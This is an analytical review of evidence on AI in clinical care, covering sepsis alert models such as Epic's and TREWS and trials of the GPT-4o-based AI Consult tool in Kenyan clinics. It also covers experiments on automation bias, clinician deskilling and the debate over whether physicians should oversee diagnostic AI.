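Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the weighted sum with many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and found the score in each system that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

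| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. Wong and colleagues also tested it using only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a body culture or a lactate test (a blood test for poor oxygen supply to tissues). Its AUC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, so the model isn't just detecting orders that doctors place when they already suspect sepsis.

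The 60% figure is generous because the study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, which the model needs to give reliable scores that early. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the model caught roughly 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The definition of sepsis also required clinicians to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the study could not include cases that nobody treated.

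The model easily passes a 5% threshold if a hospital counts patients, because between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. But it fails if each score above the cut-off counts as a separate alert and only sepsis in the next 12 hours counts as correct, because staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduces their number, but Wong and colleagues found that most of the remaining alerts were still false.

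As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, by Epic's count, while more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes how clinicians work with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which was developed at Johns Hopkins. The developers trained the system on five years of records from three hospitals. It distinguishes several forms of sepsis and accounts for other illnesses that can make a patient look septic. An alert leads to a page where the clinician records whether she thinks the patient has sepsis.

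After feedback from clinicians, one hospital's version of the system waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert. Like raising the alert threshold, this reduces false alerts but gives clinicians somewhat less warning.

Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 encounters, sent 31,591 alerts and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The paper credits TREWS's better reception largely to the nurses and doctors who helped design it. That is plausible, but staff probably also respond more to a system whose alerts are right more often. The 38% isn't directly comparable with Epic's figures, because it rests on the opinions of clinicians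 who had already seen the alert.

In the best-known result, in-hospital mortality among patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged was 18.7% lower, after adjustment, if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Bayesian Health uses this finding to promote its sepsis monitor. *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, a May 2026 company announcement in Health IT Outcomes, states that patients are 18% less likely to die when clinicians act on the company's alerts in time.

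The study can't show that the alerts saved lives, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. It compared prompt responses with slow ones, which were not randomly assigned. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of bias for this reason. Staff may respond faster to patients who are more clearly infected, or on shifts with more nurses, and both factors could affect survival regardless of response speed.

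Suppose the alerts have no effect on mortality. On well-staffed shifts 10% of flagged patients die, and on short-staffed shifts 15% do. Each kind of shift has 100 alerts, and clinicians promptly confirm 80 of them on well-staffed shifts and 40 on short-staffed ones. Mortality is then 11.7% after a prompt response and 13.8% after a slow one, a relative reduction of 15% even though the alerts did nothing. The real study adjusted for differences between patients, which helps, but it could only adjust for differences the records captured. The bias could also make the alerts look less effective than they are if staff responded faster to the sickest patients.

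A before-and-after study of COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that sends alerts to emergency department nurses, avoids this problem. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that after COMPOSER was introduced, sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points and compliance with the standard set of sepsis treatments rose by five points. The relative fall in deaths was about 17%, after adjustment for season, patient mix and existing trends. Other changes at the same time could still explain part of the fall.

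### Trials of sepsis alerts

Randomized trials are scarce, and the most dramatic result is hard to trust. *Negative Spillover* (2023) discusses a trial in which adding a machine-learning alert cut deaths in intensive care by more than half. The same clinicians treated patients with and without the extra alert, so it may have drawn their attention from one group to the other, which would exaggerate the benefit. The same competition for staff time raises F.

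*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a cluster-randomized trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% of those who received usual care. This is good evidence that alerts can speed up treatment, though faster treatment doesn't guarantee that more patients survive.

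The largest trial, SCREEN, ran on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia from 2019 to 2021 and included 60,055 patients. The software used a simple rule, not a learned model, and sent an alert if a patient had two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state) within 12 hours. All wards began with silent alerts, and groups of wards switched to visible ones in random order until every ward had them.

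Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of patients with visible alerts died in hospital by day 90, compared with 3.1% of those without. After adjustment for time period and ward, the alerts were associated with 15% lower mortality. Adjustment is reasonable in this design because wards with visible alerts were mostly observed later, when the patients were different. For example, 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group. But the estimated benefit depends entirely on how well a statistical model separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

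The adjusted result implies one death prevented for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths in total. Yet after an alert, staff gave fluids within 12 hours to only about 330 more patients than expected from the silent wards' rate, and new antibiotics to about 370 more. Preventing one death for every two or three extra patients treated would be remarkable. The alerts may have helped in other ways, such as closer observation, but this rough check suggests the true effect is probably smaller than 15%.

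There were also signs of harm. New infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often follows antibiotic treatment, were 30% more likely after adjustment. New dialysis was 20% more likely, and emergency calls for cardiac or respiratory arrest were 24% more likely. Fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure, though. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticizes the published paper for a one-sentence conclusion that omits the crude result and the fact that the trial counted only deaths in hospital.

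### Who should set the threshold

A vendor can't choose one cut-off score for all its customers. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a cut-off of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. The vendor also doesn't know how many patients a hospital's staff can check, or how the hospital weighs a missed case against a false alert.

The hospital should probably set the threshold. A unit knows its own workload best, but a short-staffed unit has an incentive to raise the threshold until the alerts stop, and it would not see the patients it missed as a result. The hospital can allow different settings in the emergency department and on the wards, provided that somebody outside the unit checks the missed cases. The vendor's role is to supply a tested model and the data needed to choose a threshold.

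To recalibrate a score, a hospital first runs the model silently and groups patients by score. It counts how many in each group later developed sepsis that staff had not yet recognized. If 5% of patients with scores around 30 did, a score of 30 is that hospital's equivalent of a 5% threshold. Fine-tuning refits the model itself on the hospital's past patients. All four systems in the 2026 study did this before launch, so their results don't show how an untuned copy would perform.

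The right threshold can change when new kinds of patients arrive, a laboratory changes its equipment, or doctors start ordering tests earlier, because conditions then differ from those in which the hospital tested the model. The quickest sign is a sudden jump in the number of alerts, which appears within days. Accuracy takes longer to measure. If a ward gets 20 alerts a week and about a fifth are correct, it needs about 250 alerts, or 12 weeks, to estimate that share to within five percentage points.

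The alerts also distort the data used to check them. A nurse who sees an alert may order a culture and antibiotics, and researchers use those orders to help decide whether a patient had sepsis. The model then looks more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues looked for this effect and found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version went live. But all four systems were already using the old version's alerts, so the comparison did not include a period without alerts. Silencing a random share of alerts would be a better test. SCREEN's silent wards show that this is possible, although hospitals may not want to withhold alerts they already trust.

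### When the alert also places the order

So far, F has been the burden of checking on a patient who turns out to be fine. If the software acts by itself, F becomes the burden of an unnecessary action, which varies by action, so each action needs its own threshold.

Calling a team to the bedside is a fairly mild step. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study of an alert for deteriorating patients that automatically activated the hospital's rapid response team. Deaths were lower with the alert, and the team was activated more often. The study doesn't prove that the alert caused the fall in deaths, but a mistaken call mainly wastes the team's time, which is a serious problem only if the team is needed elsewhere.

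Antibiotics are different because they can cause allergic reactions, gut infections and resistant bacteria. If a hospital considers a delay for one septic patient as bad as four needless courses, its threshold for ordering antibiotics is a 20% risk of sepsis. In three of the four Epic systems, flagged patients had an average risk of at least 20%. But patients just above the alert cut-off have a lower risk than the average, so many of them should not get antibiotics automatically.

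M also shrinks, because the alternative to an automatic order is an alert to a clinician, and automation saves only the time she would have taken to respond. Clinicians evaluated 53% of TREWS alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours, so most of the benefit would come from the alerts that nobody answers. A hospital could let the software order a blood test if an alert goes unanswered for an hour, and still require a clinician to approve antibiotics.

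Automatic orders would also affect the model's inputs. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so software that ordered antibiotics could have raised the patient's score. A system that ordered both cultures and antibiotics could turn some of its false alarms into recorded cases of sepsis, and a hospital that checked the system's accuracy against those records would count those alarms as correct.

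## Language-model warnings in Kenyan clinics

A large language model can read a clinician's notes and reply in sentences, so a single system can comment on almost any illness, whereas a sepsis model uses a fixed set of measurements to score one condition. Researchers have tested few such language-model systems in randomized trials. One is AI Consult, an advisory system at Penda Health, a private chain of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi.

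Clinical officers see most of Penda's patients. They complete three years of medical training and a supervised internship, and they diagnose and prescribe on their own authority. Vyonne Njeri, one of the officers, says her team may see five or six patients an hour (Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

### From a button to a background check

In the first version, launched in February 2024, an officer pressed a button to ask for advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but that officers often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. This is a serious weakness in a safety check, because an officer who has overlooked a problem has no reason to ask about it.

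The second version, from January 2025, checks every visit automatically. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

1. The officer fills in one of five parts of the record: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines. When she clicks away from it, the software sends the model everything she has entered so far, without the patient's identity.
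2. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads this together with a fixed prompt. The prompt describes Penda's clinics, summarizes the relevant guidelines and gives examples of green, yellow and red cases.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up, which she must acknowledge before she can continue.
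5. Even after a red warning, she can leave her plan as it is. If she changes the entry, the model checks it again.

Njeri described a yellow warning about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She had assumed it was a cold, but the message pointed out a fast heart rate and told her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

Penda sets the alert threshold by describing in the prompt what counts as serious, and adjusts it by rewriting that description. The formula for sepsis alerts cannot set this threshold directly, because the warnings use colours rather than probabilities. Penda classified missing vital signs as red, but became more lenient about missing details of the patient's history because the first prompt produced too many red warnings about them.

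Penda also had to adjust when the check ran. At first it ran when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, acknowledging one red warning could trigger a check of the next section while it was still half-written, which produced another red warning.

### The 2025 study

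Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult, 57 in total. For the other 49, the model ran silently, so the researchers could see which warnings it would have sent.

OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The raters did not know about the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. After a one-month introductory period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment, 32% fewer in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

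In absolute terms, the tool prevented one diagnostic error per 18 visits and one treatment error per 14. These figures imply that clinicians without it made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits and treatment errors in about 57%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* cautions that these high baseline rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported benefit.

When two raters scored the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement would probably make the tool look less effective, because it blurs the difference between the groups. A more worrying possibility is that the raters were partly scoring the writing. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record more, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters long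 with it and 490 without. The raters never met the patients, so they couldn't easily tell whether a clinician had skipped an examination or just hadn't recorded it.

When two language models rated the same kind of notes, the reductions in treatment errors were larger, at 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because clinicians had been revising their notes to clear warnings from a similar model. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

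Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

### Red warnings left unresolved

Penda mainly measured whether clinicians acted on the advice by the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last check of at least one section was still red. At the start this share was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the warnings were resolving hardly any more problems than those who couldn't.

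Penda then made the software faster and began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers'. They also asked clinicians to write notes during the visit, because a warning about a prescription is of little use once the patient has collected the medicine. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which was compatible with no effect, to 13%.

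Coaching probably helped, but the study can't isolate its effect, because Penda was also improving the prompts and the speed. The clinicians who left the most visits in red improved at first and then slipped back.

Clinicians also began to avoid triggering red warnings. The share of visits in which at least one section was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. Learning may be part of the explanation, but clinicians whose managers track their red warnings also have a reason to learn which phrases prevent them.

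The colours did carry information about most kinds of error. This table gives the share of visits in which physician raters found an error, by the colour of the model's final check:

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

Clinicians could learn almost nothing from the colour shown for tests. A green tick for treatment was also weak reassurance, since the raters found errors in a third of those visits.

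Incident reports describe two patients who died after the model's warnings were not acted on. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after seeing a clinician without AI Consult. The model was running in the background and produced several red warnings, but they were not shown to the clinician. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died after the model had repeatedly advised giving oxygen. It was early in the rollout, when red warnings did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

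### The randomized trial

A more rigorous test of patient outcomes began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who didn't know the group assignments phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Six Kenyan family physicians, who didn't know the assignments either, then decided which patients had a treatment failure. A treatment failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to more advanced care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

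Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, as they did in the SCREEN sepsis trial. Here that is probably because the researchers randomized officers, and the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, compared with 90 and 585 at Pipeline. If Zimmerman's patients were more likely to have a treatment failure, they would raise the AI group's overall rate even if the tool helped them. Comparing officers within the same clinic removes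 that problem, so the adjusted estimate is the better one. But Michigan Public's description of the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures leaves out that the AI group had more of them before adjustment.

The physicians also rated 2,000 notes. With AI, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher and those of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher. Narrower measures of care barely changed. Officers with AI were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, to diagnose high blood pressure or to identify malnourished children. They classified slightly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%), perhaps because the model had helped them recognize that some already had it. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

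There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to AI Consult. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The physicians also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

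### Why outcomes did not measurably improve

The trial had too few patients to detect a modest benefit because it was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues partly blame a lower failure rate than they expected, but the rate in the control group was 2.0%, matching their assumption. The confidence interval makes a benefit as large as a halving unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

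A rough calculation shows how small a realistic benefit might be. If treatment errors cause every treatment failure, all errors are equally dangerous, and AI Consult prevents 13% of errors, as in the 2025 study, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Under the trial's planning assumptions, detecting that difference would take roughly 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave Michigan Public a similar figure of 139,000. The trial could therefore easily have produced the same result whether the earlier reduction in errors was real or the tool did nothing for patients.

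Most of these patients would have recovered whatever the officer prescribed. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up on their own. If officers without AI made treatment errors in 57% of visits and 2% of patients had a treatment failure within two weeks, at most about one error in 28 led to a failure.

But some of the other errors may do harm later. Untreated high blood pressure rarely causes a stroke within 14 days, and a needless antibiotic contributes to resistance that may harm someone else. At day 14, these errors look the same as harmless ones. Judging care by return visits can even make bad prescribing look better. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who got inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones, perhaps because patients who leave with the drugs they wanted are more satisfied. Distinguishing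 harmless errors from those that do harm later would require longer follow-up, such as measuring blood pressure after six months.

Officers also fully followed only 20% of the red warnings that the physicians reviewed. They partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The physicians thought the officer's choice was justified in 28% of cases. In at least 289 of the 716 unjustified cases, the officer must have partly followed the advice, so getting officers to notice the warnings would not be enough.

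Researchers could not measure how much this mattered by comparing patients whose officers followed the advice with other patients, because officers choose which advice to follow. They could instead randomize the coaching. Some officers in the control group had probably also used AI Consult before the trial. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would be smaller.

In an earlier review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 visits in which officers used the button-operated version. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). Officers adopted at least part of that advice in 58% of cases, but acted on beneficial advice in only 22%.

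Inertia may explain part of this apparent automation bias. In an audit of the 37 most serious cases, most of the problems were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's note. An officer can "adopt" such advice by changing nothing, but she usually has to revise her plan to benefit from a correction. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

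The notes may have improved more than the care did. This would explain why ratings of the notes in the trial rose sharply while prescribing and diagnosis of specific conditions hardly changed. But those specific measures covered fewer patients, and some were too imprecise to rule out a useful improvement. Testing this explanation properly requires a judge who has also examined the patient.

### A judge who has seen the patient

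*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker interviewed each of 660 patients and wrote a care plan, then wrote a revised plan after receiving comments from a language model. Neither plan affected treatment. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated each patient, and later assessed both of the health worker's plans without being told which was which.

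Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of encounters. University physicians who read the notes for 59 of the patients agreed that the plans had improved. The physicians who had examined the patients mostly saw no difference.

| Who judged the plans | Patients | Plans with an error before AI | Change with AI, in percentage points (95% interval) |
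|---|---|---|---|
| University physicians, from notes | 59 | 63% | −16 (−24 to −7) |
| On-site physicians, same patients | 59 | 93% | −4 (−13 to +6) |
| On-site physicians, main sample | 450 | 64% | −1 (−4 to +2) |

The result in the last row is more informative than the Penda trial's inconclusive one because it rules out all but a small improvement by this measure. The comparison between the two groups of physicians is weaker evidence. It covers 59 patients, whom the researchers chose because the on-site physician had rated the original plan very harmful or rated the two plans very differently.

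On-site physicians can also be wrong. The university physicians gave more credit for attention to high blood pressure, which the on-site physicians may have considered irrelevant to the patient's complaint that day. The university physicians were right if treating the high blood pressure would have prevented strokes years later.

Laboratory tests provide a check independent of either group's opinion. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. After reading the model's comments, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests. They also ordered 27 more anaemia tests, only one of which was positive. Of the 49 patients with anaemia, 45 had no anaemia test in the health workers' original plans and 44 had none in the revised plans. The on-site physicians also missed 45, which is a good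 reason not to treat their plans as the correct answer.

The model made nearly four suggestions per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have had no clear effect either way. Health workers followed a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer. They were therefore only slightly more likely to follow helpful suggestions than others.

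One explanation is that the model saw only what the health worker had written. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by giving the model the physician's description of the patient instead. Its suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

The Nigerian study shows that people who read notes can see a large improvement where people who examined the patients see almost none. This weakens the case for relying on ratings of notes alone, which provide the clearest evidence for AI Consult. It does not show that Penda's improvements were limited to the notes, because the two settings differed. The Nigerian health workers had a different role and did not have to treat anyone, and they received one set of comments on a finished plan, without Penda's colour coding or months of coaching.

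Both the 2025 study and the randomized trial used GPT-4o, which later models have far surpassed. Penda chose it partly for speed and can replace it without rebuilding the system. A stronger model might send fewer pointless warnings and identify more of what is missing from a note. However, physicians considered 92% of GPT-4o's red-warning advice safe and appropriate, and officers fully followed only a fifth of it, so a better model would not necessarily change patient outcomes. Results could also differ in richer countries, where the standard of care is already high, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

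## Whether clinicians catch wrong AI advice

Clinicians can reject a bad recommendation from an advisory system, so these systems are often considered safer than autonomous ones. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, warns that this safeguard depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Penda's records can't be used to measure how often review fails, because the model's output there often agreed with a mistake the officer had already made. A more direct test is to randomly assign some clinicians to receive advice with planted errors.

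### Experiments with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of this kind in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the answers.

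The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, since half the recommendations in the flawed group were correct. If both groups did equally well on the correct ones, physicians offered a wrong recommendation still got the diagnosis right about 62% of the time. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of these physicians never saw the error.

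The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes an experiment with 223 health professionals that did include such a group. Correct AI advice made participants far more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without help.

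An earlier imaging study, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

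| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A hospital would probably not buy a system that was wrong on 30% of mammograms. With a more accurate system, radiologists would see fewer errors but would also have less reason to doubt any particular reading.

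AI can mislead clinicians and still help them overall. A review of automation complacency (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 crossover study in which AI made clinicians faster and more accurate, but nearly half of the errors they made with it were associated with automation bias. In interviews, all of the clinicians denied having been misled, so a hospital learns little by asking its staff whether they check the AI's advice.

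One trial with real patients, however, found evidence that physicians did not copy the AI's advice wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from the notes of those whose patients had not. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly between the two groups. The trial didn't include planted errors, so it can't show that the physicians would have caught one.

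### Experience, training, explanations and confidence displays

Experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions, which lowered accuracy by about 37 percentage points among the most experienced and by 60 among the least experienced.

It is less clear whether training helps. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial didn't include any.

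*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A language model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. To use the explanation as a check, the physician has to compare it with the patient or the scan, and the review reports that people defer to the software more when that is difficult. The hope that explanations can, in principle, help physicians check a diagnosis is behind *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment on different formats of explanation in radiology.

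Confidence displays have better evidence. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

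That is about half the loss in the 2025 trial, although the two trials used different physicians and different models. The benefit may also depend on where the errors come from. The researchers inserted these errors into ChatGPT's answers, so the three other models had a good chance of detecting them. If ChatGPT gets a case wrong on its own, the other three may get it wrong too, and the physician would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

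### Loss of skill

A reviewer also needs to be able to do the task, and that ability may decline if the AI usually does it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The study compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths. Afterward, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in a smaller share of unaided examinations.

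The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods could explain some of the decline. It also doesn't show whether doctors lost ability or changed their habits. Doctors used to a box appearing around each growth may search less carefully when the software is off, and might recover within a few weeks of working without it. The researchers measured detection, not later cancers.

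Clinics could learn more by having doctors perform some examinations without AI throughout the year and tracking the results. This would also keep the doctors in practice for days when the software fails.

### More oversight or less

AMIA wants human oversight to increase with potential harm. It would reserve the strictest regulation for systems that are fully autonomous or act directly on patient data, and it notes that people generally regard systems mediated by a clinician as lower risk. It doubts that bedside checks alone are enough, because clinicians have years of medical training but little or none in how algorithms work. It therefore wants developers to disclose their training data and the system's limits. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, also supports oversight, saying in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop."

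Days before Whyte's comments, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued the opposite in a JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026). They wrote that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having a physician correct its errors will probably make the results worse.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. It found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. The essay attributes this partly to loss of skill and partly to algorithm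 aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

Two of the four have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. All four acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations.

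Algorithm aversion and automation bias look like opposites, since one means rejecting too much advice and the other accepting too much. A reviewer can suffer from both if she can't tell good advice from bad. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its right answers that she spoils:

accuracy after review = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

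Review improves accuracy only if c ÷ s is greater than a ÷ (1 − a).

Suppose a physician reviewing an AI's answers corrects 40% of the wrong ones and wrongly changes 10% of the right ones. If the AI is right 60% of the time, her review raises accuracy to 70%. If the AI is right 83% of the time, the same review lowers accuracy to 81.5%, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to change. For her review not to lower accuracy, she would have to be about five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one when the AI is right 83% of the time, and 19 times as likely when it is right 95% of the time.

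AMIA's principle should therefore apply only if reviewers correct more answers than they spoil, because higher stakes increase the harm of bad review as well as the value of good review. But accuracy counts all errors equally, so a physician who catches most of the fatal mistakes and introduces a few trivial ones could lower the accuracy figure and still save lives.

### The Microsoft comparison

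The 83% in this example comes from a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. It tested MAI-DxO, a system that uses language models to simulate a panel of doctors, choosing questions and tests one step at a time. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

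A gap that large is strong evidence that the system is better than an individual generalist at diagnosing from written information. It is less certain that the system would be better with real patients. Everyone in the journal cases had something seriously wrong, so the cases can't show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a cold. The simulation also answered every question clearly and invented plausible results for tests that the original case didn't include. Real patients forget things and contradict themselves, and some are too ill to answer. Hospitals also send hard cases to specialists, whom the study did not include.

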